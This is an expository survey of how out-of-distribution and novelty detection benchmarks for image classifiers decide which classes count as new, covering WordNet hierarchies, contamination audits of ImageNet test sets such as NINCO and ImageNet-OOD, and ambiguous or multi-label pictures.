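The designers of a BREEDS test decide in advance that the papillon belongs in the same class as the bloodhound. The training pictures alone could not settle this. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky illustrate why with a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. During training, the classes are just output 1 and output 2. An engineer could rename output 1 from "dog" to "animal" without changing the network's weights, and a cat would then no longer count as novel.

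If the network confidently chose output 1 when shown cats, it would be behaving like an animal classifier, but whether that choice was correct would still depend on what the system's users take output 1 to mean. If a phone app labels a cat "dog", its users will reasonably consider that a mistake. The ambiguity is most serious in research benchmarks, where there may be no users and the class names come from an existing list.

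Yang and colleagues faced this problem when choosing novel classes to test ImageNet-1K classifiers. They gave each known class the broadest meaning that still kept it separate from the others. To do this, they found the common ancestor of every pair of known classes in WordNet, then moved each known class up to just below a common ancestor. In a simple tree, this means a class expands until one more step would bring in another known class. They excluded anything inside an expanded class from the novel classes.

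Suppose a hierarchy divides things into animals, plants and artefacts. Animals are dogs, cats or horses, and artefacts are vehicles or furniture. If the known classes are "dog" and "vehicle", their lowest common ancestor is "thing", so each expands to the class directly below "thing" that contains it. "Dog" becomes "animal", and "vehicle" becomes "artefact". Cats, horses and furniture all fall inside these expanded classes, so only plants count as novel.

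If the engineers add "cat" to the known classes, dogs and cats share the ancestor "animal", so neither class can expand to cover it, and horses become novel. This makes sense, because a classifier that separates dogs from cats can no longer be treated as a general animal classifier. But it also makes a horse's novelty depend on whether the label set includes cats.

The result also depends on the levels in the hierarchy. Suppose the known classes are "dog" and "horse", both directly under "animal". "Dog" then stays as it is, and a cat is novel. If the hierarchy also had a "pet" level containing dogs and cats, "dog" would expand to "pet" and the cat would no longer be novel.

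The rule is a cautious way to build a test because it excludes cases on which reasonable people could disagree. It is less useful for a working system, which has to handle any cats it encounters.

### Flagging whatever the classifier gets wrong

Failure detection seems to avoid the question of what is novel, because it depends only on whether the classifier labels an input correctly. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) proposes that a system should accept the classifier's answer f(x) if it equals the true label y and reject it otherwise. Jaeger and colleagues use an equivalent rule.

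The case for this definition starts from the purpose of a detector, which most papers on novelty detection describe as preventing a classifier's errors. Those papers then test whether the detector can identify data from another source. Jaeger and colleagues point out that this test rewards a detector for accepting familiar inputs even when the classifier gets them wrong. The test can also penalise a detector for accepting an unfamiliar input that the classifier gets right. Averly and Chao argue that a robust model should be allowed to classify such inputs, while a weaker model should reject the ones it would get wrong.

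The definition also removes the need to decide how strange a picture must look before it counts as novel. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* with CIFAR-10 pictures at increasing levels of brightness. A network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38% as the pictures got brighter. Any line between normal and novel brightness would be arbitrary, but it is usually easy to check whether the network labelled a given picture correctly.

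The change in definition can alter which detectors look best. Jaeger and colleagues measured the error rate among the answers a system keeps, averaged over all thresholds. With the plain softmax score, one network's average error rate on Entity-13 was 0.8% for seen subtypes and 17.5% for unseen ones. None of the more elaborate methods they tested beat softmax scores across the full range of causes of error. Methods from novelty detection did best mainly on far novelty. Yang and colleagues also found that the softmax score was best at detecting failures.

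Guérin and colleagues call the failure-based definition unambiguous, which is true once every picture has a true label. They assume an "oracle" supplies these labels, but for an unseen subtype, choosing the true label is the original problem. Suppose a Living-17 classifier labels a papillon "dog". The system should keep that answer if the true label is "dog" and reject it as wrong if the true label is "papillon". Averly and Chao's rule counts any prediction as an error when the true label is outside the classifier's label set, and Guérin and colleagues likewise write that a model "cannot be correct" on novel classes. Someone must therefore decide whether the papillon is a novel class before judging whether the classifier failed.

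Su and colleagues' results show how much this decision matters. Their ResNet-50 gave the correct superclass for 56.8% of the pictures of unseen subtypes in Living-17. The table shows what share of those pictures an ideal detector would flag under different definitions of a novel class.

| Definition of what to flag | Share of unseen-subtype pictures to flag |
|---|---|
| Pictures that belong to none of the known superclasses | 0% |
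| Pictures that the classifier gives the wrong superclass | 43.2% |
| Pictures whose subtype was missing from training | 100% |
| Pictures whose predicted label differs from the name of the subtype | 100% |

The second and fourth rows both use failure-based definitions. They differ only in how finely the true labels divide dogs and other animals.

Jaeger and colleagues treat an unseen breed as a variation within a known class, so the superclass is the correct answer, and reserve "new class" for pictures that fit none of the training categories. This is sensible for their example, a classifier of apes and bears, but would be a poor choice for a system meant to distinguish species of ape. Failure-based definitions settle much of the uncertainty about blurred, bright or otherwise altered pictures, but for subtypes they rely on the same label set as the older definitions.

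### Asking when an error would be costly

A system's designers can also decide when to flag an input by comparing the cost of a mistake with the cost of asking for help. The idea of letting a classifier abstain is old, and Jaeger and colleagues trace it to a 1957 paper on character recognition by C. Chow. In a simple version, p is the probability that acting without help leads to an error, L is the cost of that error and c is the cost of asking an expert who is always right. Asking is cheaper on average if

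p × L > c

Suppose a mushroom of a kind missing from the training data has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and asking an expert counts as a loss of 2 units. If someone plans to eat the mushroom, an error might mean a loss of 500 units. The expected loss from going ahead without asking is then 0.02 × 500 = 10 units, so the system should ask. If someone is only sorting holiday photographs, an error might mean a loss of 1 unit. The expected loss is then 0.02 units, so the system should not ask, and this would hold even if an error were certain. The two choices have the same expected loss when an error means a loss of 100 units.

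The picture and the probability are identical in both cases, and the calculation doesn't depend on whether the mushroom belongs to a new class. This is useful because acting on a correct label can still be dangerous. In Entity-13, "mushroom" is one of the unseen subtypes of "produce", alongside strawberries and bananas. A classifier that answers "produce" passes the test and makes no error under a failure-based definition with those labels, but someone deciding whether to eat the mushroom can't learn from that answer whether it is poisonous. For that person, the error in the formula has to mean mistaking a dangerous mushroom for a safe one.

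The calculation needs an accurate error probability, and a network's own estimates are least reliable on unseen subtypes. On unseen subtypes in Living-17, the ResNet-50 tested by Su and colleagues had an average confidence of 84.4%, which implies an error rate of 15.6%, but the actual rate was 43.2%. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 10 units and asking carries a penalty of 2. The network's average confidence gives an expected penalty of about 1.6 units for answering, so the system would not ask, but the actual error rate gives about 4.3 units, so it should ask.

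Su and colleagues tried to correct the confidence values with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax. When they chose the constant using new pictures of seen subtypes, the calibration error on the unseen subtypes in Living-17 fell from 27.6 to 19.6 points. A constant chosen on the unseen subtypes removed most of the calibration error, but using it requires knowing in advance which inputs are unseen. A designer who expects new subtypes may therefore need to assume a higher error rate than the network's confidence implies.

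With a sound estimate of the probability, the cost rule determines when to ask an expert, but not what the mushroom is. Two people could agree that an expert should look at it while one considers it a new species and the other an odd specimen of a known one. That disagreement matters if the system's operators want to collect examples of new classes and add them to the label set, a use for which Yang and colleagues think new-class detection is still needed. The operators then have to decide whether the mushroom gets its own label or joins an existing class, and they can't decide that from how much harm a single wrong answer would do.

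## How do test sets decide which classes are new?

Researchers who build a test set have to decide whether thousands of pictures show new classes, and they seldom examine every picture. They usually take an existing collection of labelled photographs, drop the classes that match known classes and count the rest as novel, as Zhang and colleagues do in OpenOOD v1.5. This saves work because other people have already collected and labelled the pictures.

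Comparing label names fails when the two lists have different granularity. CIFAR-10 has the class "cat", and TinyImageNet has "tabby cat". ImageNet-1K has "dough" and "hay", while the test sets that researchers pair with it include "pastry dough" and "hayfield". Because the names don't match, the comparison counts the tabby cat, the pastry dough and the hayfield as novel, although each belongs to a known class.

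A class hierarchy can catch some of these cases. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses WordNet to compare the 200 classes of TinyImageNet with those of CIFAR-100. It removes 42 TinyImageNet classes, including "school bus" and "bullet train", which are descendants of the CIFAR-100 classes "bus" and "train". CIFAR-100 labels have no WordNet identifiers, so someone has to decide where each one belongs in the hierarchy. The method also finds only the overlaps that WordNet records.

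### Dogs on both sides of the CIFAR tests

One popular test treated all of CIFAR-10's test pictures as known and all of TinyImageNet's as novel. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that about 15% of the TinyImageNet pictures belonged to a CIFAR-10 class. These pictures included six breeds of dog and three kinds of cat.

Several detectors had scored above 99% on this test, which is suspiciously high. Let q be the share of supposedly novel pictures that show known classes. If a detector scores those pictures like any other known picture, each of them gets a higher novelty score than a random known picture about half the time. Even if the detector ranks all the truly novel pictures correctly, its AUROC is then only

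q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/2

For q = 0.15, this is 92.5%. A detector can score 99% only by giving most of TinyImageNet's golden retrievers higher novelty scores than CIFAR-10's images. Since "dog" is a known class in both datasets, the detector must be responding to some other difference between them.

Yang, Wang and colleagues counted the matching TinyImageNet classes as known in the test. They also searched the remaining classes by hand for pictures that contained a known object. The table shows the effect on three detectors. The false acceptance rate (FPR95) is the share of novel pictures that a detector accepts as known at the threshold that accepts 95% of the known ones.

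| Detector | AUROC, original | AUROC, relabelled | False acceptance, original | False acceptance, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN (adjusted softmax values) | 99.8% | 88.8% | 0.5% | 55.0% |
| Energy | 99.5% | 90.4% | 1.6% | 50.6% |
| MCD (trained with extra novel pictures) | 99.9% | 88.9% | 0.01% | 68.6% |

Zhang and colleagues deal with the overlap in their CIFAR-10 test by removing 1,203 pictures from TinyImageNet and 1,305 from Places365, a collection of scenes. This is simpler, but the test can no longer show whether a detector rejects pictures of dogs because they come from a different dataset.

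The same mismatch can affect training. Some detectors learn from a pool of unlabelled pictures that their designers assume are novel, and training teaches the network to spread its softmax values evenly over all known classes for these pictures. If the pool contains tabby cats, the network learns to give cats low confidence. To avoid this, Yang, Wang and colleagues cluster labelled and unlabelled pictures together by their features. When one known class makes up more than a set share of a cluster, the unlabelled pictures in that cluster get its label. Fang, Easwaran and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Graph Cut for Multi-granularity Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a graph of similar pictures for the same purpose and test their method on the relabelled CIFAR sets. They attribute the problem to differences in label granularity.

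### An audit of the ImageNet test sets

The problem is worse for ImageNet-1K, whose 1,000 classes cover much of what people photograph. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random pictures from each commonly used test set. It counted a picture as novel only if it showed no object from any known class, even in the background. It left out unclear pictures, which were at most 6.7% of any sample.

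| Test set | Source of the pictures | Share showing a known class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Species photographs from iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| C-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | Classes dropped after ImageNet's 2010 contest | 26.9% |
| Textures | Objects with 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
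| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Open Images, a general photograph collection | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

With samples of 400, the highest figures have a margin of error of about five points, which is far too small to justify assuming that these pictures are novel.

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, the source label names a known class or a subset of one. Places contains 50 kinds of scene chosen because they were "not present" in ImageNet-1K, but "hayfield" and "cornfield" fall under the known classes "hay" and "corn". SSB has "rainbow lorikeet" where ImageNet-1K has "lorikeet", and ImageNet-1K-OOD has "king vulture" where ImageNet-1K has "vulture". The largest group in Species is fungi, most of which belong to the known class "mushroom".

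In incidental contamination, the label is new but the picture also contains a known object. A photograph of a table knife may include a plate, and the stripes in a picture labelled "striped" may belong to a zebra. Comparing labels more carefully would not find these pictures. In Textures, an earlier team had removed four patterns that matched known classes, such as "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", but 20% of the remaining pictures still showed a known class. The percentages in the table combine the two kinds of contamination, so only part of each percentage comes from differences in label granularity.

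### How contamination penalises better detectors

Suppose a test has 100 supposedly novel pictures, but half of them show a known object. Detector A accepts 45 of the 50 pictures of known objects and wrongly accepts 5 of the 50 novel ones. Detector B accepts only 20 of the known and 15 of the novel. The test counts every acceptance as an error, so the false acceptance rate is 50% for A and 35% for B. B appears to be better, although it is worse on both kinds of picture. Without the pictures of known objects, the rates are 10% for A and 30% for B.

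Bitterwolf and colleagues found real cases of this by comparing a strong vision transformer with the weaker ResNet-50. One test picture shows a flying fox, which is truly novel, with oranges in the background. The transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence to accept the picture, which the test counted as a mistake. ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so its detector flagged the picture as novel, and the test counted this as correct.

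Contamination also hides differences between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated pictures from their Species sample, the transformer's false acceptance rate fell by 26 points with the softmax score and by 33 points with the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far a picture's features lie from the average features of the nearest known class. More than 85% of one strong detector's apparent errors on Species were pictures that contained a known object.

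Later results suggest that some detectors get good scores on these sets by rejecting known classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) combined a highly accurate classifier, EVA02-L, with 21 detectors and tested them on the original, uncleaned sets. The detector with the lowest false acceptance rate on Places accepted 25% of the pictures. Since the audit found known objects in about 60% of Places pictures, that detector must have rejected more than half of the pictures with known objects. The best AUROC on Places was 95%, while the formula above gives a limit of about 70% for a detector that scores known objects as known.

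Flagging these pictures can be reasonable. One of the audit's examples shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it. "Pole" is a known class, but few people would call this a picture of a pole. Even so, the detector with the best score on Places may be one that often rejects known classes in unfamiliar settings.

### NINCO: checking every picture

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and challenging test set for ImageNet-1K requires checking the pictures by hand, because any software that could filter them would already have solved the detection problem. They therefore built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes.

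They first chose candidate classes, mostly from existing datasets. Of the final classes, 35 came from the Species dataset and seven from a collection of food pictures. Others came from datasets of nursing-home objects and scenes, and from new web searches. For each candidate, they consulted WordNet's definitions, iNaturalist's taxonomy and Wikipedia to decide whether it fell outside all 1,000 known classes.

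They then inspected every picture themselves, with a classifier's five best guesses beside each one to remind them of known classes they might have overlooked. They removed a picture if a known object was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if the novel object was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks.

It can be hard to decide whether a class is new when some names for a known class are broader than others. ImageNet-1K has a class whose WordNet entry lists the names "orangutan", "orang", "orangutang" and "Pongo pygmaeus". The scientific name refers only to the Bornean orangutan, so by that name a Sumatran orangutan might count as novel. But the people who collected ImageNet searched for each name in an entry, and a photograph of a Sumatran orangutan would fit the name "orangutan". Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore required a novel class to fall outside every name in every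 known entry, which rules out the Sumatran orangutan.

NINCO treats the northern elephant seal as a novel class rather than a "sea lion", partly because it lacks external ears. NINCO also includes the Galápagos fur seal. Fur seals have external ears and belong to the same family as sea lions, so a designer who interpreted "sea lion" more broadly might have left them out.

These decisions strongly affect the results. The best detector in the study, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, averaged a false acceptance rate of 27.5% across the 64 classes. It wrongly accepted 98% of the fur seals, 91% of the cat-faced spiders and 84% of the doughnuts. It often confused the spiders with the known class "barn spider", and it confused the doughnuts with bagels. It made no errors on several other classes, including a species of wallflower.

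A classifier trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a "fur seal" class, labelled 92% of the same fur seal pictures correctly and only 6% as sea lions. So the detector's failure doesn't mean that the two classes look identical.

Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge that they did not choose the classes at random, since nobody has a list of everything a classifier might encounter. A different set of 64 classes, chosen just as carefully, could give a much higher or lower average. They recommend publishing the result for each class so readers can look at the classes that matter for their use.

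### ImageNet-OOD: leaving out the animals

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky drew all the pictures of novel classes in ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K, which shares its hierarchy and collection process with ImageNet-1K, the source of the known classes. They did this so that a detector could not succeed by detecting a change of dataset.

They first removed the 1,000 known classes and all their ancestors and descendants in WordNet. Removing ancestors is necessary because a broad class such as "frozen dessert" can contain pictures of the known class "ice cream". This step misses some overlaps because WordNet doesn't record every relation between classes. Its animal classes inconsistently mix biological groups with everyday categories. Cattle are herbivores, for example, but WordNet doesn't list "herbivore" as an ancestor of "cattle", so "herbivore" stays in the pool with its pictures of cattle.

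Bitterwolf and colleagues found similar faults. In WordNet, "police dog" is neither above nor below any other class of dog, although most of its pictures show German shepherds. The same is true of "alley cat" and the other cat classes. A program that follows the links in the hierarchy would count both as novel.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky responded by excluding everything under "organism". The published class list contains no animals, but it still includes "astronaut", "nurse" and "mango", even though WordNet also classifies people and plants as organisms.

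This left 5,074 candidate classes. Checking each against all 1,000 known classes would have taken more than five million comparisons, so they compared each candidate only with known classes that shared its direct parent, as "oven" and "microwave" share "kitchen appliance". This reduced the number of comparisons to 13,831. From these candidates they selected 1,000 classes by looking at sample pictures. They then expanded each known class to its broadest meaning, as in the dog-and-vehicle example, and removed anything that fell inside it.

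The shortcut can fail because some classes that are far apart in the hierarchy look alike. An aqualung is a piece of breathing equipment and a scuba diver is a person, so WordNet places them far apart, yet nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver wearing one. To catch such cases, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky examined the 1,000 remaining pictures whose features were closest to those of known pictures, and removed "aqualung". The final set has 31,807 pictures in 637 classes, including fried eggs and capacitors.

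### What detectors respond to

On ImageNet-OOD, the advantage of newer detectors over the plain softmax score almost disappeared. The table gives the average AUROC over 13 convolutional networks. The first two columns test novel pictures against ordinary ImageNet-1K pictures. In the last column, the known pictures are sketches of ImageNet-1K classes and the novel ones are photographs from ImageNet-OOD.

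| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against sketches of known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Max-Logit (largest raw number) | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| ViM (combines features and raw numbers) | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B (simplifies the features) | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

ASH-B beat the softmax score by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but was slightly worse on ImageNet-OOD. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky looked at the pictures the detectors disagreed on most. ViM tended to flag pictures that resembled textures, and ASH-B those containing text. OpenImage-O seems to have more pictures of unusual kinds, which would explain much of the newer detectors' advantage there.

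Every value in the last column is below 50%, which means the detectors usually gave a sketch of a known class a higher novelty score than a photograph of a new class. They were more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift. The softmax score was the least affected.

One picture of an ostrich shows the same tendency. ViM ranked the original as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. After the researchers zoomed in on it, that fell to 62%, although the classifier was still 98% confident of the right answer.

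Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also ran the detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has no known classes, so a sound detector should score about 50%. The detectors scored about that on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to flag blurred ImageNet pictures as novel and accept noisy ones as familiar. Some of their scores therefore depend on image properties unrelated to anything the network has learned.

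The finding that newer detectors add little may not hold for other networks, because all 13 networks tested were convolutional and trained on ImageNet-1K. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that replacing the softmax score with the Mahalanobis score lowered AUROC from 82% to 76% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, but raised it from 87% to 95% for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Whether a detector is an improvement can therefore depend as much on the network as on the test set.

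### With or without animals

To work around WordNet's faults, ImageNet-OOD leaves out all animal classes, while NINCO takes most of its classes from iNaturalist's species photographs and uses biological taxonomy to settle difficult cases. iNaturalist's labels are better suited to this than WordNet's because experts have checked which species each photograph shows.

Leaving out animals makes ImageNet-OOD easier to defend, but it removes the part of ImageNet-1K where the labels are finest. The known classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, so an unseen breed is a natural example of a near novel class, but ImageNet-OOD can't test for it. NINCO tests closely related species, such as the fur seal and the cat-faced spider.

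NINCO's weakness is that its pictures come from other datasets. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky point out that a detector may respond to differences in how people took or collected the photographs, which would make a new species seem easier to detect than it is. NINCO is also much smaller, with a tenth as many classes. Because the two sets have different weaknesses, good results on both are more convincing than good results on only one.

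### Test sets in current use

NINCO has become a standard test. It and SSB-hard make up the near group for ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5, which papers from 2026 still use. The audit found known classes in 42% of the pictures in one of these two test sets.

Some researchers now avoid the most contaminated test sets. *COSTARR* (2025), which introduces a new detector, cites the audit's finding of more than 40% overlap in test sets drawn from ImageNet-21K. It instead uses NINCO, OpenImage-O, iNaturalist plants and Textures, although it also cites the 20% contamination in Textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues have published the 2,715 pictures that passed their audit, so researchers can report results on these as well as on the original sets.

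Checking the test pictures does not catch every error. *Decodable but Not Detectable* describes a faulty benchmark in which the data used to fit the detector still included training pictures of the supposedly novel class, so the detector learned to treat that class as normal.

### Novel pictures inside ImageNet

The newest audit looks for the opposite mistake, where pictures of novel objects are labelled as known. A recent project, ReImageNet, relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet-1K, which most tests use as known examples. Its annotators could not assign 2,597 of the pictures to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues rechecked these to see which were truly novel.

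Two annotators judged each picture separately, using a description from a language model, the results of a reverse image search, the original label and examples of the known classes most likely to cause confusion. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined, and all three had to agree on a verdict. A picture counted as novel only if the annotators could name what it showed and found no object from a known class in it. One picture labelled "electric ray", for example, actually shows a Denison barb, an unrelated fish.

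The Fi-ImageNet-1k test set contains 655 pictures, covering 522 classes, that its creators confirmed as novel. They plan to release it once their paper is accepted. In 358 of the pictures, the object belongs to a class closely related to the original label, such as another breed, another species of the same genus or a nearly identical musical instrument. These pictures had been in the known set because earlier annotators accepted the closely related label.

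The new set is much harder than earlier ones. The table gives the lowest false acceptance rate that Rozumnyi and colleagues got from any of their 21 detectors with EVA02-L.

| Test set | Pictures | Lowest false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% |

With 655 pictures, the last figure has a margin of error of up to four points, which is small compared with the gap. Part of the difficulty comes from how the pictures were selected. People had already mistaken each one for a member of a known class, and all come from the same source as the known pictures, so a detector can't use a change of dataset as a clue. The training pictures went through similar labelling and probably contain similar mistakes. If so, a network may have learned from its own training data that some of these fish are electric rays.

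The recheck also shows that careful people often disagree about what is new. ReImageNet's annotators had marked 474 of the pictures as belonging to no ImageNet-1K class. The second team confirmed only 205 of these as novel and found a known class in 197. Across all 2,597 pictures, the second team found a known class in 962 and could not settle on an answer for 980.

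## What if an object fits several classes, or none clearly?

People may disagree about an object's class because the picture lacks the information needed to decide, because more than one label is correct, or because the boundary between two classes is vague. A novelty detector should respond differently in each case, but it can't distinguish the cases using a single novelty score.

### Violin or viola

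A viola looks like a slightly larger violin, and Yang and colleagues consider the two virtually indistinguishable unless they are side by side. ImageNet-1K has the class "violin" but not "viola", so a photograph of a viola is novel, but nothing in it shows this. If pictures of the two instruments look the same, every detector will give them the same range of scores and get an AUROC of 50%. Yang and colleagues kept such classes out of ImageNet-OOD.

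When a picture could show either a violin or a viola, the detector should report both possibilities and the probability of each. If viola is the novel class and one in ten similar photographs shows a viola, the picture has a 10% chance of being novel.

Information from outside the picture can sometimes settle which label is correct. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the ReImageNet project, describes a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper". A reverse image search traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the annotators changed the label to "sidewinder", a North American snake that looks almost the same. To decide whether a yellow car was a taxi, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (*When does dough become a bagel?*, 2022) identified the city from a bridge in the background, then found pictures of that city's taxis with the same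 car model and style of licence plate.

Some doubts about what an image shows are not worth reporting. *HumblePRM* (2026), which studies when a model should decline to answer, counts an image as ambiguous only if its plausible interpretations call for different responses and one of them is unsafe. A device that could be either a home electronics project or an illicit mechanism would qualify, but a violin that might be a viola normally would not.

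### A diver wearing an aqualung

A photograph of a diver wearing an aqualung fits both "scuba diver" and "aqualung". ImageNet-1K has only the first label, so the picture contains a known class and a novel one. A detector that examines objects separately should name the diver and flag the aqualung as novel. A detector that gives one answer for the whole picture needs a rule for mixed cases, such as NINCO's, under which a picture with any known object is not novel.

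Many pictures fit several of the known classes. No ImageNet-1K class is an ancestor of another in WordNet, but *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) found that many classes overlap. Indian and African elephants are also "tuskers", and "laptop" and "notebook" now mean the same thing. Some classes are parts of others, as a "car wheel" is part of a "sports car". One picture labelled "computer mouse" also shows objects from at least 11 other known classes. For these pictures, the right output is a list of labels with no novelty flag.

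### Dough or bagel

Vasudevan and colleagues took their title from a picture of an unbaked bagel, which was labelled "dough" but which a model classified as "bagel". A sharper photograph would not settle which label is right, because there is no agreed point at which dough becomes a bagel.

ImageNet-1K includes both "dough" and "bagel", so a novelty detector should report an image that could be either as a borderline case between two known classes. For a classifier trained with the label "dough" but not "bagel", the same image would be on the border between known and novel, and someone would have to choose a rule for such cases.

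The ReImageNet annotators faced a similar question about whether a toy gun is a gun. They added a "rendition" mark for toys, drawings and other imitations, which lets users of the data decide whether to count them.

Vague class boundaries and labelling errors often occur together. WordNet defines a "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat and a "tabby" as a cat with a grey or tawny coat "mottled with black". Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on the training pictures labelled "tiger cat". It classified 57% as tabbies, 24% as tigers and only 7% as tiger cats. The tabby classifications reflect the overlap between the two definitions, but many of the pictures classified as tigers are mislabelled pictures of tigers.

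### One score for different kinds of doubt

Softmax values must sum to one, so two correct labels have to share that total. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues tried replacing softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. The table shows what an ideal network would output for the two most likely classes, assuming its label set includes every class named.

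| Picture | Softmax values | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Violin or viola | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Diver wearing an aqualung | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Unbaked bagel | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Object from no known class | Low values across many classes | 0 and 0 |

With softmax values, the novelty score is 0.5 for each of the first three pictures, although none is novel. Separate outputs reduce the diver's score to zero, but they cannot distinguish a picture that lacks information from one that falls on a class's vague boundary, because that distinction depends on whether further evidence would help.

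Separate outputs also need training pictures with complete labels. If half the pictures of divers have only the label "scuba diver" and the other half only "aqualung", the network will learn to output about 0.5 for each. Beyer and colleagues trained a network with separate outputs on ImageNet's single labels and found small gains in accuracy, but they did not test novelty detection.

The same confusion can arise in detectors trained without labels. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) examines a score based on the norm of the vector a network uses to represent an image. The score is usually low for images unlike the training data, and it separates galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans from ordinary photographs with an AUROC of 80% to 95%. But it also tends to be low when an object is small, partly hidden or surrounded by other objects, so a low score alone doesn't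 show which of these is the cause.

### How many ImageNet pictures fit several classes?

Beyer and colleagues produced one of the first large sets of multiple labels for ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. They collected suggestions from a group of image models and kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it. Five people then reviewed each of the remaining 24,889 pictures. For each suggested label, they answered "yes" if they were 95% sure the object was present, "no" if they were 95% sure it was absent, and "maybe" otherwise. The team combined these answers using a statistical method that accounted for each person's error rate.

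About 29% of the reviewed pictures showed several objects or an object with several equivalent labels. For 3,163 pictures, no label survived.

The study also found that networks had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tended to use. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match ImageNet's label about 30% of the time, but two of the best networks matched it 71% of the time. High confidence in one label can therefore reflect the annotators' habits, even when other labels fit equally well.

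*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) asked annotators to label each distinct object in 10,000 pictures and found several classes in about 20% of them. Later estimates are higher. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) relabelled 625 of the 1,000 classes and found several labels in roughly 40% of the pictures. Volkov and colleagues put the share at 33.3% for the whole validation set, compared with 14.9% for Beyer and colleagues' labels. They also judge about 12% of the original labels to be wrong.

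The figure depends partly on the annotators' instructions. Volkov and colleagues first asked for every visible object, including some that covered only a few dozen pixels. The results depended on how hard each person looked, so the team changed the instructions to ask only for objects that stand out on first viewing. They attribute their high figure to the original, exhaustive approach.

### How experts settle disputed pictures

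Vasudevan and colleagues examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a large vision transformer made on about 20,000 ImageNet pictures that already had multiple labels. Five reviewers each judged the 221 predictions that no earlier panel had assessed, then discussed the pictures they disagreed on. The majority decided, and a tie counted as "unclear". In several cases, one reviewer changed the outcome by noticing evidence that the others had missed.

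The panel then reviewed all the remaining mistakes and often overturned earlier decisions. In the end, 298 of the 676 predictions (44%) were correct, were unclear, or had a faulty original label. The reviewers used the existing validation pictures to decide where each class ended, even when the pictures conflicted with their own understanding of the class name. This made their decisions more consistent, but it also preserved the choices of the people who first collected the pictures.

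Of the 378 mistakes that remained, 14.3% involved an object that resembled a known class but belonged to none. For example, the model called a chinchilla a hamster. A good novelty detector could have caught these errors. In most of the other mistakes, the model confused similar known classes, so "novel" would also have been wrong.

Separate groups of experts often label the same picture differently. Kisel and colleagues compared four earlier relabelling studies and found that about 57% of the validation pictures had been reviewed in more than one study, but only 33% of the full set had identical labels in every study that reviewed them. Language models can help with some disputes. When GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators about difficult pictures, the annotators accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time.

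Disputed pictures are especially common in tests built from images that models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined the ImageNet pictures in ImageNet-Hard, one such test. Beyer and colleagues' reviewers had accepted none of the suggested labels for 39% of these pictures, compared with 6% of the whole validation set. A low score on such a test may therefore partly reflect faulty labels.

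### Finding unknown objects in a scene

An image classifier gives an answer for the whole picture, but an object detector must first decide which parts of the picture to examine. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, distinguish three tasks that involve unknown objects:

- **OSOD-I:** find the known objects without mistaking unknown ones for them.
- **OSOD-II:** find the known objects and every unknown object of any kind.
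- **OSOD-III:** find the known objects and any unknown ones that belong to a chosen superclass, such as animals.

They argue that OSOD-II is ill-posed because nobody can list everything that counts as an object. A car's tyres, mirrors and headlights, for example, could each be an object. A detector for a fixed list of classes avoids this problem because it detects only those classes and treats everything else as background.

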